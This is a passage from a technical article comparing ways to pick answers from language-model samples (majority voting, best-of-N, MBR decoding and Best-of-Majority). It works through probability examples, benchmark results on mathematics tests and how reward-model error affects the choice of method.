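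Ichihara and colleagues conclude that MBR decoding tends to approach its optimum faster than MAP decoding does in several cases. But they compare upper bounds on the loss that they have not shown to be tight, so the method with the smaller bound may not have the smaller loss. The losses are also measured differently, in expected utility for MBR decoding and in the probability of the chosen output for MAP decoding. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect MBR decoding to do well, but the evidence that it beats MAP decoding comes from the earlier experiments.

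### Majority voting and best-of-N

For a mathematics problem with a short answer, the natural utility is 0–1, which counts only exact matches. MBR decoding with this utility picks the most frequent answer, which is majority voting. It is also equivalent to MAP decoding, so the consensus answer is an estimate of the model's most probable answer. Best-of-N instead picks the answer from the same samples that a separate reward model scores highest.

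Majority voting succeeds if the right answer is the most common one, while best-of-N can succeed even when the right answer appears only once, provided the reward model gives it the highest score.

Suppose each sample has a 5 per cent chance of being the right answer and a 20 per cent chance of being one particular wrong answer. The right answer appears at least once among 50 samples with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, so best-of-N usually succeeds if the reward model is perfect. Voting usually fails, and drawing more samples makes failure more likely.

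Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 per cent and no wrong answer has more than 10 per cent. The reward model is usually accurate, but it scores one wrong sample in 100 above every right one. With 500 samples, voting is almost certain to succeed. Best-of-N succeeds only if the reward model overrates none of the 300 or so wrong samples, and the chance of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 10 samples, about six would be wrong, and that chance would be 94 per cent. Drawing more samples makes best-of-N worse here, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

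The two methods also respond differently to more varied samples. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o mini write 100 solutions to each of a set of programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any solution passed hidden tests. With the same prompt every time, the model solved 82.1 per cent of the problems. Adding varied advice on how to approach them raised this to 89.9 per cent, while adding irrelevant text didn't help. The hidden tests act as a perfect checker, so the experiment measures only whether a right answer appears, not whether a reward model would score it highest.

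Wang and colleagues found that this benefit can disappear under majority voting. For example, one prompt might give the right answer to problem 1 in 10 per cent of samples but never solve problem 2, while another does the reverse. With 100 samples from the first prompt, a perfect checker will almost certainly find a right answer to problem 1 but never to problem 2. With 50 samples from each prompt, its chance is 99.5 per cent on each problem. But the right answer to each problem now makes up only about 5 per cent of the samples, so it is unlikely to win a vote.

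### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm draws N samples and discards any answer that makes up less than a threshold share α of them. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward, or the k highest if the user can submit several. With α = 0, it is ordinary best-of-N.

Di and colleagues prove that majority voting can keep failing no matter how many samples it uses, even when an exact reward is available. The proof also covers weighted voting, which multiplies an answer's frequency by a number that rises with its reward. In an example based on their construction, the policy gives the right answer (reward 1) 10 per cent of the time, a half-right answer (reward 0.5) 40 per cent and a worthless one (reward 0) 50 per cent. Plain voting picks the worthless answer. If the weights equal the rewards, weighted voting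 picks the half-right answer, which scores 0.20 against 0.10 for the right one. Best-of-N with the same exact rewards and 50 samples finds the right answer 99.5 per cent of the time.

Best-of-N has the opposite weakness, because an inaccurate reward model can greatly overrate rare answers. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the policy's own answers. An answer with probability π contributes π times its squared error to that average, so its error can be at most

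ε / √π.

If ε is 0.02, the reward model's error is at most 0.2 on an answer that has a 1 per cent chance of being sampled. For an answer with a 0.01 per cent chance, the limit rises to 2, which is no constraint when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Best-of-N finds more of these rare answers as it draws more samples. In the worst case, its loss grows in proportion to √(Nε²/k) until it reaches a constant.

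Discarding the rare answers limits this damage. If the right answer has a probability of 1/C, and N is large compared with C, the expected loss of Best-of-Majority is at most roughly

ε* + √(Cε²/k),

where ε* is the reward model's error on the right answer, and the formula leaves out constant factors. The limit doesn't grow with N, and Di and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They call this pessimism, because the algorithm relies on the reward model only for answers that the policy gives fairly often.

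The guarantee depends on choosing a suitable threshold α, which the proof sets at three quarters of the right answer's probability. The user doesn't know that probability. If α is too high, the algorithm discards the right answer before the reward model can score it.

### The results on mathematics problems

Di and colleagues sampled answers from a language model with four billion parameters and scored them with a reward model trained for mathematics. They drew 2,000 samples per problem for GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 500 for two sets of competition problems. Each answer's reward was the average over the samples that reached it, so even their best-of-N did some averaging. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method could submit only one answer.

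| Test | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | Best-of-Majority, best α tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| MATH-500 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| AIME24 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 |

Voting beat best-of-N by 2.8 points on MATH-500 but lost by 16.6 points on AIME24, a much harder test. This is expected, because voting succeeds only when the model's most common answer is right. That was the case for most of the MATH-500 problems but only about a third of the AIME24 problems. Only a method that can choose a less common answer could solve the other AIME24 problems.

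The large gap on AIME24 is less certain than it looks because it amounts to five problems out of 30. Even if best-of-N solved every problem that voting solved and five more, a sign test would give p = 0.06.

The last column of the table overstates Best-of-Majority's performance, because each result uses the threshold that did best on that same test. The best threshold on MATH-500 was 0.015, but with that threshold Best-of-Majority solved only 50.0 per cent of AIME24 problems, fewer than best-of-N. A fixed threshold of 0.005 gives a fairer comparison, and with it Best-of-Majority matched or beat both other methods on all three tests.

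Best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of AIME24 samples increased from 100 to 2,000, while voting continued to perform poorly. Best-of-Majority was steadier, and it also did well overall with a weaker reward model not trained specifically for mathematics.

The filter was less useful when each method could submit ten answers. On AIME24, best-of-N solved 73.3 per cent of the problems. Best-of-Majority matched it with α = 0.003 but solved only 60.0 per cent with α = 0.015, because the stricter filter removed too many right answers. Unusual answers are more worth keeping when a user can check several.

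### What predicted the winner

In the mathematics trials, the clearest predictor of which method does better is whether the right answer is the policy's most common one. A developer can use a small set of problems with known answers to estimate how often this happens, and how often the reward model picks out the right answer when it is not the most common.

The RNA results depended on the energy parameters and on how the method balanced missed pairs against false ones. Researchers could choose both using molecules with known structures. For proteins, the consensus did best when many low-energy candidates lay near the native structure. This is harder to check in advance, because a researcher who doesn't know the native structure can see that a cluster is large but not whether it is near it.

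None of these trials selected among trained reward models or policies. Choi and Kim's simulations come closer, because they compared the most probable reward with the mean reward when the true reward was known. But they used small artificial tasks, and the mean reward isn't a medoid. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. used trained reward models, but they compared ensembles with single models, not a medoid with the lowest-loss candidate.

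A developer could run a direct trial by training several groups of reward models and picking the lowest-loss model and the medoid from each. Each chosen model would then select outputs by best-of-N, and people would compare the outputs without knowing which rule had been used to pick the model. Many comparisons within one group would show only which of two particular models was better, so the developer would need many groups. With 12 independent groups, one rule's model would have to win in at least ten for a two-sided sign test to be significant at the 5 per cent level.
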